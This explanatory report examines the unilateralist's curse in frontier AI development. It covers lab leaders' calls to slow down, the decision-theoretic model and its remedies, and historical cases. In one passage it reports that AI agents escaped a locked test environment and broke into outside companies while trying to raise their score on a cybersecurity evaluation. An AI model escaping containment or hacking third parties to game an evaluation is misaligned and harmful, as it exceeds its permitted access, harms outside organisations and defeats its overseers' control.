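# The unilateralist's curse in AI development, and whether labs, funders and advocates can still change its course

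## The question and who can act on it

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, the frontier labs, do most of this work; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In the second half of 2026, their leaders began to say publicly that development was going too fast. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

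They went further on 30 November, when Amodei set out principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future*, by co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may outstrip people. Between the first essay and these proposals, the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but Congress had passed nothing. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

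ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that the labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit, plans to sell shares to the public and a White House anxious about China all push the other way. More than a thousand lab employees had already written, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Altman and Brockman add that OpenAI makes its safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that it paused training and evaluation in September "at a real competitive cost".

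The claim that "no lab can slow alone" is imprecise, because OpenAI did pause alone, and Anthropic has since put off its next big training run by at least six weeks. But a single lab can't make the others slow down, and going first puts it at some disadvantage.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the usual diagnosis in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead, whatever the others do. Decision theory offers another diagnosis, the unilateralist's curse, in which a group acts too often because any one member can act alone on a fallible estimate of the common good. The curse can arise even among well-meaning people who don't fear rivals, if they disagree about whether a step is wise and the doubters can't stop the most optimistic one from taking it.

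### From pretraining to release

A frontier model goes through several stages before the public sees it, and at each one somebody can decide otherwise.

In pretraining, the first stage, a program adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model gets good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. This uses many specialised chips for weeks or months, so a company has to commit the money and machines in advance. Its leaders decide whether and when to start the run, and how large to make it.

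A freshly pretrained model mostly continues whatever text it gets. To make it useful, the company trains it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and uses reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed) to make it better at long tasks such as programming. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can also improve its results considerably. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the frontier AI laws then in preparation largely assumed that greater capability would come from bigger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to this longer computation, often called "reasoning". Companies still use pretraining, the stage that Anthropic has just postponed, but the worry about the rules seems right, because a law that counts only the computation spent in pretraining will miss a model that improves afterwards.

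The next stage is internal use, when staff test the model and put it to work, often on building its successor. Anthropic disclosed in June, according to Axios, that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Things can go badly wrong at this stage. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. No rule about product launches would have applied, because this happened during a test.

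The choices here concern who may use the model, for what, and how soon. As an experiment, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for capabilities research on the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait longer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the wait would start at 60 to 90 days, safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

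Release is the stage most people hear about. The company picks a date and decides which customers get access and which requests the model will refuse. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can tighten those terms later or withdraw the model. If it publishes the parameters (open weights), anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it.

A lab can make a decision at one stage without affecting the others. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones altogether. A lab that only withheld its best model from release could still use it every day to build a stronger one. This is presumably why Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a lab starts training a frontier model, starts using one internally, or releases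 one.

### Who controls what

Lab leaders have the most direct control because they decide when and under what conditions their lab goes ahead, and what its staff work on. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), security and related work, with more than 100 to follow. But a chief executive controls only their own company, and they also have to satisfy shareholders. Anthropic's shareholders now include the public, since the company listed its shares in mid-November in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* called the biggest initial offering in history.

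Staff supply the labour and know-how, and they can refuse a task, resign or speak out. The September statements came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning, though that doesn't prove he caused them. Amodei describes a quieter way to influence other labs. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and he says those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in a practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, so it may be biased, but the mechanism is plausible because labs compete hard for the same researchers.

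Investors and donors decide whether a lab gets the money to start or grow, and sometimes on what terms. Their bargaining power is probably greatest early on, when a refusal might keep the lab from opening.

Public advocates control none of the stages. They have to work through the people who do, or through the voters and legislators who could set rules for those people. This is slow, but The Business Times judged safety legislation more likely than before, after large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and rising public concern about AI. Some advocates also dispute who should set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial races but objected to leaving the remedy to someone whose company was winning one. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technology develops where the money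 is and regulation changes where that is.

Governments can give orders to every lab on their territory, at every stage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require American companies to pace development today, with little preparation. The simplest option, it argues, is a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of models used only inside a company. But officials may not want to intervene. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups can't. No government can command a lab in another country, so Amodei adds talks with China and export controls on advanced chips to his domestic proposals.

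### Four ways to change a trajectory

A trajectory, for AI, covers when capabilities arrive and in what order, who builds them, and with what safeguards. People who argue about whether anyone can still change it often talk past each other, because they have different claims in mind:

- Someone can prevent a capability, so that nobody builds it.
- Someone can delay it, so that it arrives later than it otherwise would.
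- Someone can change who builds it first: a different company or a different country.
- Someone can change the safeguards around it, such as how thoroughly its developers test it, who may use it, and whether they can withdraw it.

Amodei's November essay takes a position on all four within a few paragraphs. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow it. He also says that authoritarian states must not get there first, and that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build and guard their models. He applies "infeasible" only to stopping or pausing, and he plainly thinks that something can still be done.

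Altman and Brockman come closer to prevention. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. But the limits they propose are "evolving" and loosen as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow, which in practice sounds largely like a conditional delay.

The four are separate claims, but one can turn into another. If one lab delays and its nearest rival doesn't, the main result may be that the rival gets there first. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Amodei says calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks that with today's models, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His argument seems fair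 for laboratory research but less convincing for lawmaking, since legislators could have used an extra year in 2023 whatever the models could do, and Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now.

The US government's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows that an actor can achieve some of the four without the others. According to Fortune (2026), two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to postpone the full launch and split the model into restricted tiers. The government didn't prevent these capabilities from being developed, since Anthropic had already trained its models and OpenAI had built something comparable. It did delay wide access by weeks, and it changed the safeguards, because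 the tiers determined who could use what. It could easily have changed who came first as well. If officials had held back only Anthropic's models, OpenAI would have had that part of the market to itself for a while.

The government delayed the release of these models, but it may not have delayed the training of their successors at all. Any claim of delay here therefore needs to specify the stage of development.

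### Counterfactual effect and replaceability

In all of this the hard part is the comparison. The counterfactual effect of a step is the difference between what happens if an actor takes it and what would have happened otherwise. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing anyway. If an engineer quits and the lab hires an equally good one the next week, she was almost fully replaceable, and her leaving changed the lab's output by about a week of work. (It may have changed other things, for instance what her former colleagues think.)

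Suppose one lab would reach some capability in January and the next lab in April. If the first lab drops out and nothing else changes, the capability arrives three months later. A gap of this size is realistic, since American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Amodei.

But that sum depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. If the second lab was hurrying only because the first was ahead, and would otherwise have finished in July, then the first lab's presence brought the capability forward by six months. Or the second lab might hire the first lab's researchers and finish in March. A new competitor can also show investors that there is room for another, and attract money that would have gone elsewhere. Anyone who says "someone else would have done it anyway" is predicting how other people will behave, and needs some evidence for that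 prediction.

Replaceability also depends on what "changing the trajectory" means. In the January and April case, the first lab is highly replaceable as a source of the capability, but it may be much less so as a source of safeguards if the second lab tests its models carelessly.

Anthropic justifies its existence with a counterfactual of this kind. Amodei's founding idea was that a careful company at the frontier could set an example that others would be pushed to follow, and so lower the total risk from AI compared with a world without the company. That comparison can't be tested directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that when Anthropic races, it induces others to race as well as to copy its safety practices, and that by Amodei's own admission it could set the example from second place. Amodei grants part of this, writing that being ahead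 "also accelerates the field", though he thinks the record vindicates the strategy overall. They largely agree on which effects exist but disagree about how big each one is and whether Anthropic's practices are good enough to be worth spreading. Neither measures the effects.

This report asks two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the unilateralist's curse describes how frontier AI came to be built, with the most optimistic of many well-meaning people in effect deciding for the rest. The second is which of the four changes anyone can still bring about now that several labs are building it, and at which stage.

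## How well-meaning agents come to act too often

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduced the curse with an invented case. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery may help others prepare defences, but it may also help someone make a terrible weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon get out.

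Everyone in this group wants what is best for the world, and they disagree only about what that is. The member with the most favorable view of publishing determines the outcome, because the information stays secret only if everyone keeps quiet. Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others want. They use a small mathematical model to calculate how often such a group will make the wrong choice.

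### The model

Suppose N agents could each take some step. The step has a true value, V*, which is positive if it would serve the common good and negative if it would harm it. This value is the same whichever agent takes the step, and the outcome depends only on whether at least one agent does.

None of the agents knows V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent of one another, and F(x) is the probability that an error is x or less. An agent acts if her estimate is positive and otherwise does nothing.

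Now take a harmful step, so that V* is below zero. An agent will wrongly think it good only if her error is large enough to lift her estimate above zero, which means that d must be greater than −V*. The probability of that is 1 − F(−V*), so she holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N agents hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case somebody acts:

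P(at least one agent acts) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

For a worked example, let the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and let V* be −1. The step is then about as harmful as a typical error is large. A single agent goes wrong only when her error exceeds 1, which happens about 15.9% of the time, so she is a fairly good judge. A group of such judges does much worse:

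| Agents able to act | Chance that all hold back | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 17.8% | 82.2% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% "for just four agents". With four agents it is actually just under 50%, and it passes 50% with five, but their argument doesn't depend on the difference.

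As the group grows, the chance that someone acts by mistake rises towards certainty. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, includes a short proof. The chance that everyone holds back is F(−V*), the chance that one agent does, raised to the power of the number of agents. If F(−V*) is less than 1, the result approaches zero as agents are added. The only exception is a step so bad that no possible error could make it look good. The same effect of group size makes it hard to keep a secret that many newspapers hold, even if most editors think that publishing would do more harm than good.

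The size of the harm also matters. With five agents, the chance that at least one takes a step is about 84% if the step is worth −0.5, 58% if it is worth −1, and 11% if it is worth −2. Multiplying each probability by the harm gives average losses of 0.42, 0.58 and 0.22. The group therefore loses most from steps of middling harm, which are not bad enough for everyone to notice. Catastrophic steps do less damage on average in this example because hardly anyone mistakes them for good ones. This result assumes that people's errors stay the same size as the stakes rise, but with an unfamiliar technology the errors may well grow.

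The group almost never misses a good step. If a step is worth +1 and any of the five can take it, it goes untaken only when all five are too cautious at once, which happens in about 1 in 10,000 cases.

These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Nobody can look up V* for a real decision, or the typical size of people's errors about it. Only the direction of the effect carries over to real cases. If people's mistakes are at least partly independent, having more people who can act alone leads to more harmful steps.

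### Why good motives and unbiased estimates don't help

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when nobody gains at the others' expense and all the agents want the same thing. They would agree at once if they learned the action's true value. Self-interest can make matters worse. In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways in which selfish agents can harm the common good. Their interests may really conflict with everyone else's, or they may overestimate what they themselves stand to gain.

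The unilateralist's curse differs from the prisoner's dilemma, which perfect information wouldn't solve. Players in the dilemma need an agreement they can enforce, while agents under the curse need better information or a different way of deciding. If a lab builds a dangerous system only because it fears that a rival will do so first, a credible promise from the rival not to build one might stop it. The same promise wouldn't stop a lab whose leaders believe the system will be good for the world.

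It's less obvious why unbiased estimates don't help. In the worked example, an agent is exactly as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it, but the mistakes don't cancel out, because an underestimate has no effect. Somebody who thinks a harmful step is even worse than it is doesn't take it, just as she wouldn't have with a perfect estimate, and her caution doesn't stop a colleague who thinks it's a good idea.

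Bias does affect the risk. If every agent overrates the step by half a unit on average, each has a 31% chance of acting wrongly, and the chance that at least one of five does so rises from 58% to 84%. If every agent underrates it by half a unit instead, the chance for five falls to 29%, but ten of these pessimists are still as likely to produce a mistake as four unbiased agents. Bostrom and colleagues accept that pessimism could sometimes help offset the curse, though they suspect such cases are rare.

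The independence assumption is less likely to hold, since people who rely on the same mistaken report will tend to make the same mistake. Five such people may behave more like one or two independent judges.

### Auctions and juries

Economists had long known of a similar problem called the winner's curse. Say five companies bid for an oil field that would be worth $100 million to any of them. Their estimates are right on average, but a typical one is off by $10 million. The highest of five such estimates will average about $112 million, so if every company bids its estimate, the winner will usually pay too much. With ten bidders, the highest estimate averages about $115 million. The company with the largest upward error wins, even if it is no more foolish than the others.

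A unilateralist situation does the same with judgements about the common good. The difference, as Bostrom and colleagues put it, is in the agents' goals: a bidder wants something that is valuable for her, while a unilateralist wants to do what is valuable for everyone. I would expect this to make the unilateralist's mistake harder to correct. A company that keeps overpaying for oil fields sees the losses in its own accounts and learns to bid below its estimates, whereas somebody who acts for the public may never see a bill. (She could still demand a higher estimate before acting, which is the counterpart of a lower bid.)

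A jury's collective judgement, by contrast, can become more reliable as the jury grows. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that this holds for any group whose members are each more likely to be right than wrong and err independently. His theorem is usually stated for majority votes, but Bostrom and colleagues state it for the average estimate, which makes the contrast with the unilateralist's curse easy to calculate.

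If the same five people, facing the same harmful step worth −1, averaged their estimates and acted only when the average was positive, their high and low errors would largely cancel, and they would go wrong about 1.3% of the time. With ten people the figure would be under 0.1%. When each person acts on her own estimate, the chance that at least one of them takes the step is 57.8% with five people and 82.2% with ten. Adding people of the same ability therefore makes mistakes rarer when the group averages its estimates and more common when each person acts on her own, even though the group has the same information in both cases.

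As a group grows, the error in its average estimate shrinks, while its highest estimate moves further from the truth. With five agents, the highest estimate is on average about 1.16 above the true value, which is enough to make a step worth −1 look slightly beneficial to the most optimistic agent. The curse comes from acting on the most favourable estimate, not from disagreement itself. A group whose members disagree can judge very well if it pools their views.

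### When one refusal is enough

The curse also has a reverse form, the spoiler case, in which an initiative needs everyone's cooperation, so the most pessimistic member can stop it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

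The same arithmetic applies when a good initiative needs everyone's agreement. Suppose the initiative is worth +1 and each of five agents has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. At least one of them will block it 57.8% of the time. If any one of them could start it alone, it would fail only about once in 10,000 times, because all five would have to misjudge it.

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto any resolution that isn't purely procedural. Bostrom and colleagues use the Council as their main real-world example, but they concede that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests. Others may reflect an honest disagreement about the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. An outsider can't easily tell which kind of veto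 this was, because governments acting from self-interest also appeal to the common good.

Requiring unanimity does guard against harmful initiatives, though. With the same five agents, a harmful initiative worth −1 would get everyone's support only about once in 10,000 times. Whoever designs the rule chooses which kind of error the group will suffer, unless they pick something in between, such as a majority vote. If a joint AI slowdown takes effect only when every frontier lab signs up, one lab that thinks it's a mistake can block it, even if all the labs mean well.

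### Steps that people can take back

The examples so far mostly involve steps that can't be undone. If people can undo a step, Bostrom and colleagues say, the problem remains "in a milder form". The group wastes resources undoing mistakes, some harm may occur before anyone notices them, and agents who disagree may waste effort by repeatedly doing and undoing the same thing.

Making actions reversible can reduce the harm from mistakes, even though mistakes may well become more common. Suppose a step would be worth −1 if it were permanent but only −0.2 if others could reverse it. The reversible step is much harder to tell apart from a harmless one, so if the agents' errors stay the same size, the chance that at least one of five takes it rises from 58% to 93%. The average loss still falls from 0.58 to about 0.19. This suggests that a group that can't control who acts should put some effort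 into making actions reversible. By this reasoning, an AI lab takes a smaller risk by keeping a new model on its own servers than by publishing the weights.

Being able to reverse a step helps only if somebody notices the harm in time. A reversible step whose harm shows up only after ten years may be as bad as a permanent one.

### Austin's rabbits

The clearest case of a bad outcome among Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. By their account, the country had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

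In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compared DNA from 187 rabbits, 62 of them from the Australian mainland. Of those 62, 57 belonged to one closely related group that stretched across thousands of kilometres, and they traced its origin to the area of England where Austin was born. An earlier genetic study had argued for several independent introductions. But Alves and colleagues found that the other lineages in their sample had stayed near Sydney, so they attribute the invasion to Austin's shipment of 24 animals.

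However, Austin was far from the first to bring rabbits. Five came with the first British fleet in 1788, and KVIA, an American broadcaster that covered the study, reported at least 90 more imports over the next 70 years. Most of these rabbits were probably domestic, and their populations died out or stayed local. Austin's shipment included wild-caught rabbits, which probably coped better with the Australian countryside.

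Dozens of people imported rabbits and one of them brought in a harmful strain, so it is wrong, or at least too simple, to say that many people could have acted and only one did. The number of importers did matter, because each importation was another chance for a harmful strain to arrive. In the model, though, the step has the same value whoever takes it, and only people's judgements of it vary. Seventy years of harmless rabbits might have misled almost anyone, and there is no sign in this history that other landowners had considered importing wild rabbits and decided against it for the public good.

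Austin's motives don't fit very well either. He wanted something to hunt on his estate. He may have sincerely believed that nobody would be worse off, but he was hardly considering the interests of the rest of Australia.

The case does show how easily one person's mistake can become everybody's problem, and how hard it can be to undo. By 1865 Austin reported that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his land, and within about fifty years they had spread over an area 13 times the size of their native range. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* describes an attempt to control them with a rabbit disease, which spread across south-eastern Australia from trial sites at the end of 1950, more than ninety years after Austin's shipment. The virus didn't get rid of them, and Alves and colleagues estimate that rabbits still cost Australian agriculture about $200 million a year.

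### Rotblat's disclosure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, comes much closer to the model's well-meaning agent. In February 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms might set off a chain reaction and a huge explosion. Bostrom et al. recount that he at first vowed to tell nobody, and that others may have kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out, he changed his mind and confided in colleagues, and so, as Bostrom et al. put it, "unilaterally triggered" Britain's atomic bomb project.

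In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he describes struggling with the decision all summer. He thought it wrong for a scientist to work on such a weapon, but he feared that German scientists "may not have the same moral scruples" and that Hitler could use it to win the war. After Germany invaded Poland, he decided that Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He began experiments in Liverpool in late 1939 and went to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in early 1944.

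There he came to think he had misjudged the danger. The Americans still weren't close to a bomb despite an enormous effort and intact resources, so Germany was unlikely to have built one. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US Department of Energy history, he asked to leave as soon as he heard in November 1944 that the Germans weren't working on a bomb. The project continued without him, and the same history describes him as the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

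Rotblat's case is good evidence that a conscientious person can take a momentous step based on an estimate he later rejects, and that changing his mind doesn't undo the step. But it doesn't show that the step was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge, and Rotblat's fear was reasonable given what he knew in 1939.

It is also doubtful that Rotblat alone triggered the British project. In March 1940 two other physicists at Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum calculating that a small sphere of one form of uranium could make a bomb, and the government set up its main scientific committee on the subject in response. Britain would quite possibly have started a project at around the same time if Rotblat had said nothing, so he may have been largely replaceable in the sense described in the previous section.

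The underlying physics was also no longer secret when he spoke. In *The Intellectual Migration*, the physicist Leo Szilard recalls writing to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February 1939 to propose that physicists in England, France and America publish nothing if uranium turned out to release neutrons, the particles that would carry a chain reaction. Joliot declined and published his results, and the attempt collapsed. This episode fits the structure of the curse more clearly than Rotblat's decision does, because several people could publish, some wanted silence, and one refusal was enough to end it. Whether it was a full case of the curse depends on why Joliot refused and whether silence would have been better.

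Rotblat thought that a British bomb might be worth having because a German one might exist, not that a bomb would be good for the world whoever built it. So the value of his step depended on who else was taking it, a factor that the model leaves out.

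## Ways to lift the curse, and the case against them

Szilard's failed pact of silence was an attempt to have physicists decide together what each could have decided alone. Bostrom and colleagues turn that idea into a general rule, the principle of conformity, for anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation. Under this rule, such a person should become less ready to act alone, to the point where a group whose members all did the same could expect to act neither too often nor too rarely. In a spoiler case, they should instead become less ready to block.

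The name "principle of conformity" is a little misleading, because agents can follow the principle without sharing the majority's opinion. The principle also doesn't specify how to find the right level of caution. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents can share what they know, correct their own estimates, or leave the decision to the group.

### Sharing information

If people disagree because they have seen different evidence, the obvious remedy is to share it. Even modest consultation helps. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, describes ten hypothetical organisations that each misjudge a tricky campaign 10% of the time. The chance that none of them launches a harmful one is about 35%. If critics inside and outside each organisation cut its error rate to 3%, that chance would rise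 to about 74%. The error rates are invented, but the example shows how much a group gains when each member becomes somewhat more reliable.

Consultation only works if people know whom to consult. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny. A government trying to consult everyone who might release the secret would have been unlikely to include a magazine.

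Sometimes the dispute is over whether to share the information. Scientists who have made a dangerous virus, for example, can't ask the world whether to reveal it without revealing it.

People can also still disagree after a full discussion. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions must agree once their conclusions are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on). But real people start from different assumptions and often can't tell what others honestly think, so Bostrom and colleagues don't rely on this result.

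### Correcting one's own estimate

An agent's choice to take a step matters only if everyone else holds back, since otherwise someone else will take it anyway. If they all hold back, they all view the step less favourably than she does. So even if she can't talk to them, she should judge the step as if she already knew this. Sensible bidders at an oil field auction do the same when they bid what the field would be worth if their own estimate were the highest.

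To put a number on the correction, Bostrom and colleagues add an assumption about the steps that people face. The true value V* now follows the same normal distribution as the errors, so good and bad steps are equally common and extreme ones are rare. Each of the N agents acts only if her estimate is above the same threshold, T. For a step of value V*, everyone holds back with probability F(T − V*)^N, so the group's payoff is

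average, over all V*, of V* × [1 − F(T − V*)^N]

The best threshold makes this average as large as possible. Raising T very slightly changes the outcome only when one agent's estimate lies right at the threshold and all the others lie below it. If steps are worth taking on average in those cases, T is too high and the group is passing up good opportunities. If they are harmful on average, T is too low. At the best threshold the two balance:

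E[V* | one estimate equals T, and the other N − 1 are below T] = 0

Here E stands for the expected value, given what follows the bar.

The threshold is zero for a single agent and 0.54 for two. An agent with an estimate of 0.54 would, on that evidence alone, expect the step to be worth about 0.27, because a high estimate is usually partly luck. Learning that the other agent's estimate fell below 0.54 lowers her expectation to exactly zero. For four agents the threshold is about 1, and the same calculation gives about 1.13 for five.

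Five agents who use this threshold take a harmful step worth −1 about 8% of the time, compared with 57.8% without it. But they also miss a good step worth +1 about 5% of the time, which almost never happens without the threshold. In a spoiler case the threshold changes sign, so each of two agents should block an initiative only if her estimate of its value is below −0.54.

To use the exact figure, an agent must know how many others could act, how good and bad steps are distributed, how large everyone's errors are and whether those errors are independent. She must also know that the others are using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues concede that real agents will start from different assumptions, share some of their information and be unsure how many agents there are. They conclude that the full calculation will often be infeasible.

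The assumption about the others' behaviour is particularly fragile. If one of two agents acts on any positive estimate, the other's best threshold rises from 0.54 to about 0.84, because the first agent's inaction is now stronger evidence against acting. With the higher threshold, the second agent avoids adding her own mistakes to the first agent's, but she can't prevent the first agent's mistakes.

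The correction still seems useful as a rule of thumb: demand more evidence than usual when many others could act and haven't. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies this to timing. If someone is about to act much earlier than her peers would, she should suspect that she is too early.

### When the evidence is only yes or no

Rational agents don't escape the curse entirely, though. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a simpler case using a method that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed for juries in 1998. In that case, several scientists could each publish a risky paper. Publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right 75% of the time.

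Suppose three scientists each plan to publish only if their own impression of publication is good. One who gets a good impression can reason that her choice matters only if the other two have stayed silent, which would mean that both got a bad impression. With one good impression and two bad ones, the chance that publication is good is only 25%, so she should stay silent too. But the others can reason the same way. If everyone stays silent whatever their impression, she learns nothing about the paper from the others' silence and should go back to trusting her own impression.

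The way out of this loop is to act at random some of the time. With 15 scientists, each one who has a good impression of the paper should publish with a probability of about 15%. They would then publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time and suppress a good one about 18% of the time. That is far better than always following their impressions, which would lead them to publish a harmful paper almost 99% of the time, but much worse than a majority vote, which would go wrong less than 2% of the time.

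Agents might stick to such a strategy even if nobody enforced it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical agents share the same goals and can't communicate, the best strategy that all of them could follow is a Nash equilibrium. This means no single agent can improve the outcome by departing from it, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating.

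However, if the strategy involves chance, the equilibrium is weak. One scientist could publish every time she had a good impression, instead of 15% of the time, and the expected outcome would be no worse. She therefore has no strong reason to keep to the 15%, and if many of the others also publish more often, the curse returns. Armstrong also thought it plausible that agents would do better if someone could assign them different roles. The 15 scientists clearly would, because if one of them decided and the other 14 always kept quiet, the group would be wrong 25% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% when they all randomise.

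Some evidence suggests that people usually don't make the correction on their own. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenarios for elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and games with real stakes for members of the public. Everyone who could impose an outcome had the same goal but different information. People usually imposed it too often, acting when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

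People in the experiments also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result. When only a few could act and they knew the stakes were high, this dislike reduced the excess action. Fear of blame can therefore partly substitute for a higher threshold for acting, though there's no reason to expect it to produce the right amount of caution.

### Leaving the decision to the group

Agents can avoid most of this reasoning if they accept a rule about who decides. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". A dissenter can still believe the group is wrong and say so, as long as she doesn't act alone. This also preserves the independent opinions that make a group's judgement worth having.

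Their simplest example is a rule that only the tallest person may decide. Height has nothing to do with wisdom, but the rule removes the bias of giving everyone a separate chance to act. The table compares this rule with other procedures for the five agents in the worked example, each of whom misjudges a step of this size 15.9% of the time.

| Procedure | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of missing a step worth +1 |
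|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One designated member decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Group acts on its average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If one designated member decides, the group's judgment is only as good as that member's, and the group wastes what the others know. A majority vote does much better because three of the five members have to make the same mistake for the group to get it wrong. The outcome also depends on the middle opinion, so one wildly optimistic member can't decide it alone. But the members have to be able to find one another, hold a vote and accept the result even if they lose.

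Existing laws and customs can sometimes lift the curse with less effort, since people already accept them. After two studies in the early 2000s that some thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and take outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but it left authors with fewer places to publish alarming results. National laws are weaker when an action's effects cross borders. If every country follows its own law, the country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to permit it, so the curse reappears among governments.

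When people can't hold a real vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person imagine one and act only if they judge that most of those able to act would approve. They say this removes the bias if people predict one another accurately, and reduces it if the optimists at least realise they are optimists.

An imaginary vote helps only if the agent has some separate evidence of what the others think, such as the fact that they've had the same opportunity for years and not taken it. Suppose an agent in the threshold example knows nothing about the others' views. If her estimate is positive, she will expect that the step is good, and so that most of the others probably think so too. She will imagine a vote in favour and go ahead, just as she would have without the exercise.

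### Who should have a vote

The obvious voters are everyone who could take the step, and this group is fairly easy to identify. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that it may already be biased, since it leaves out people who never built the means to take the step because they had decided it was a bad idea.

Ten countries might consider a project to cool the planet, and seven might decline to build the aircraft because they expect the project to do harm. A vote among the three with aircraft would probably pass, because only countries that were optimistic about the project would have prepared for it. Any technology that takes years of investment to develop raises this problem, and the fix is to include in the vote those who could have built the capacity and chose not to.

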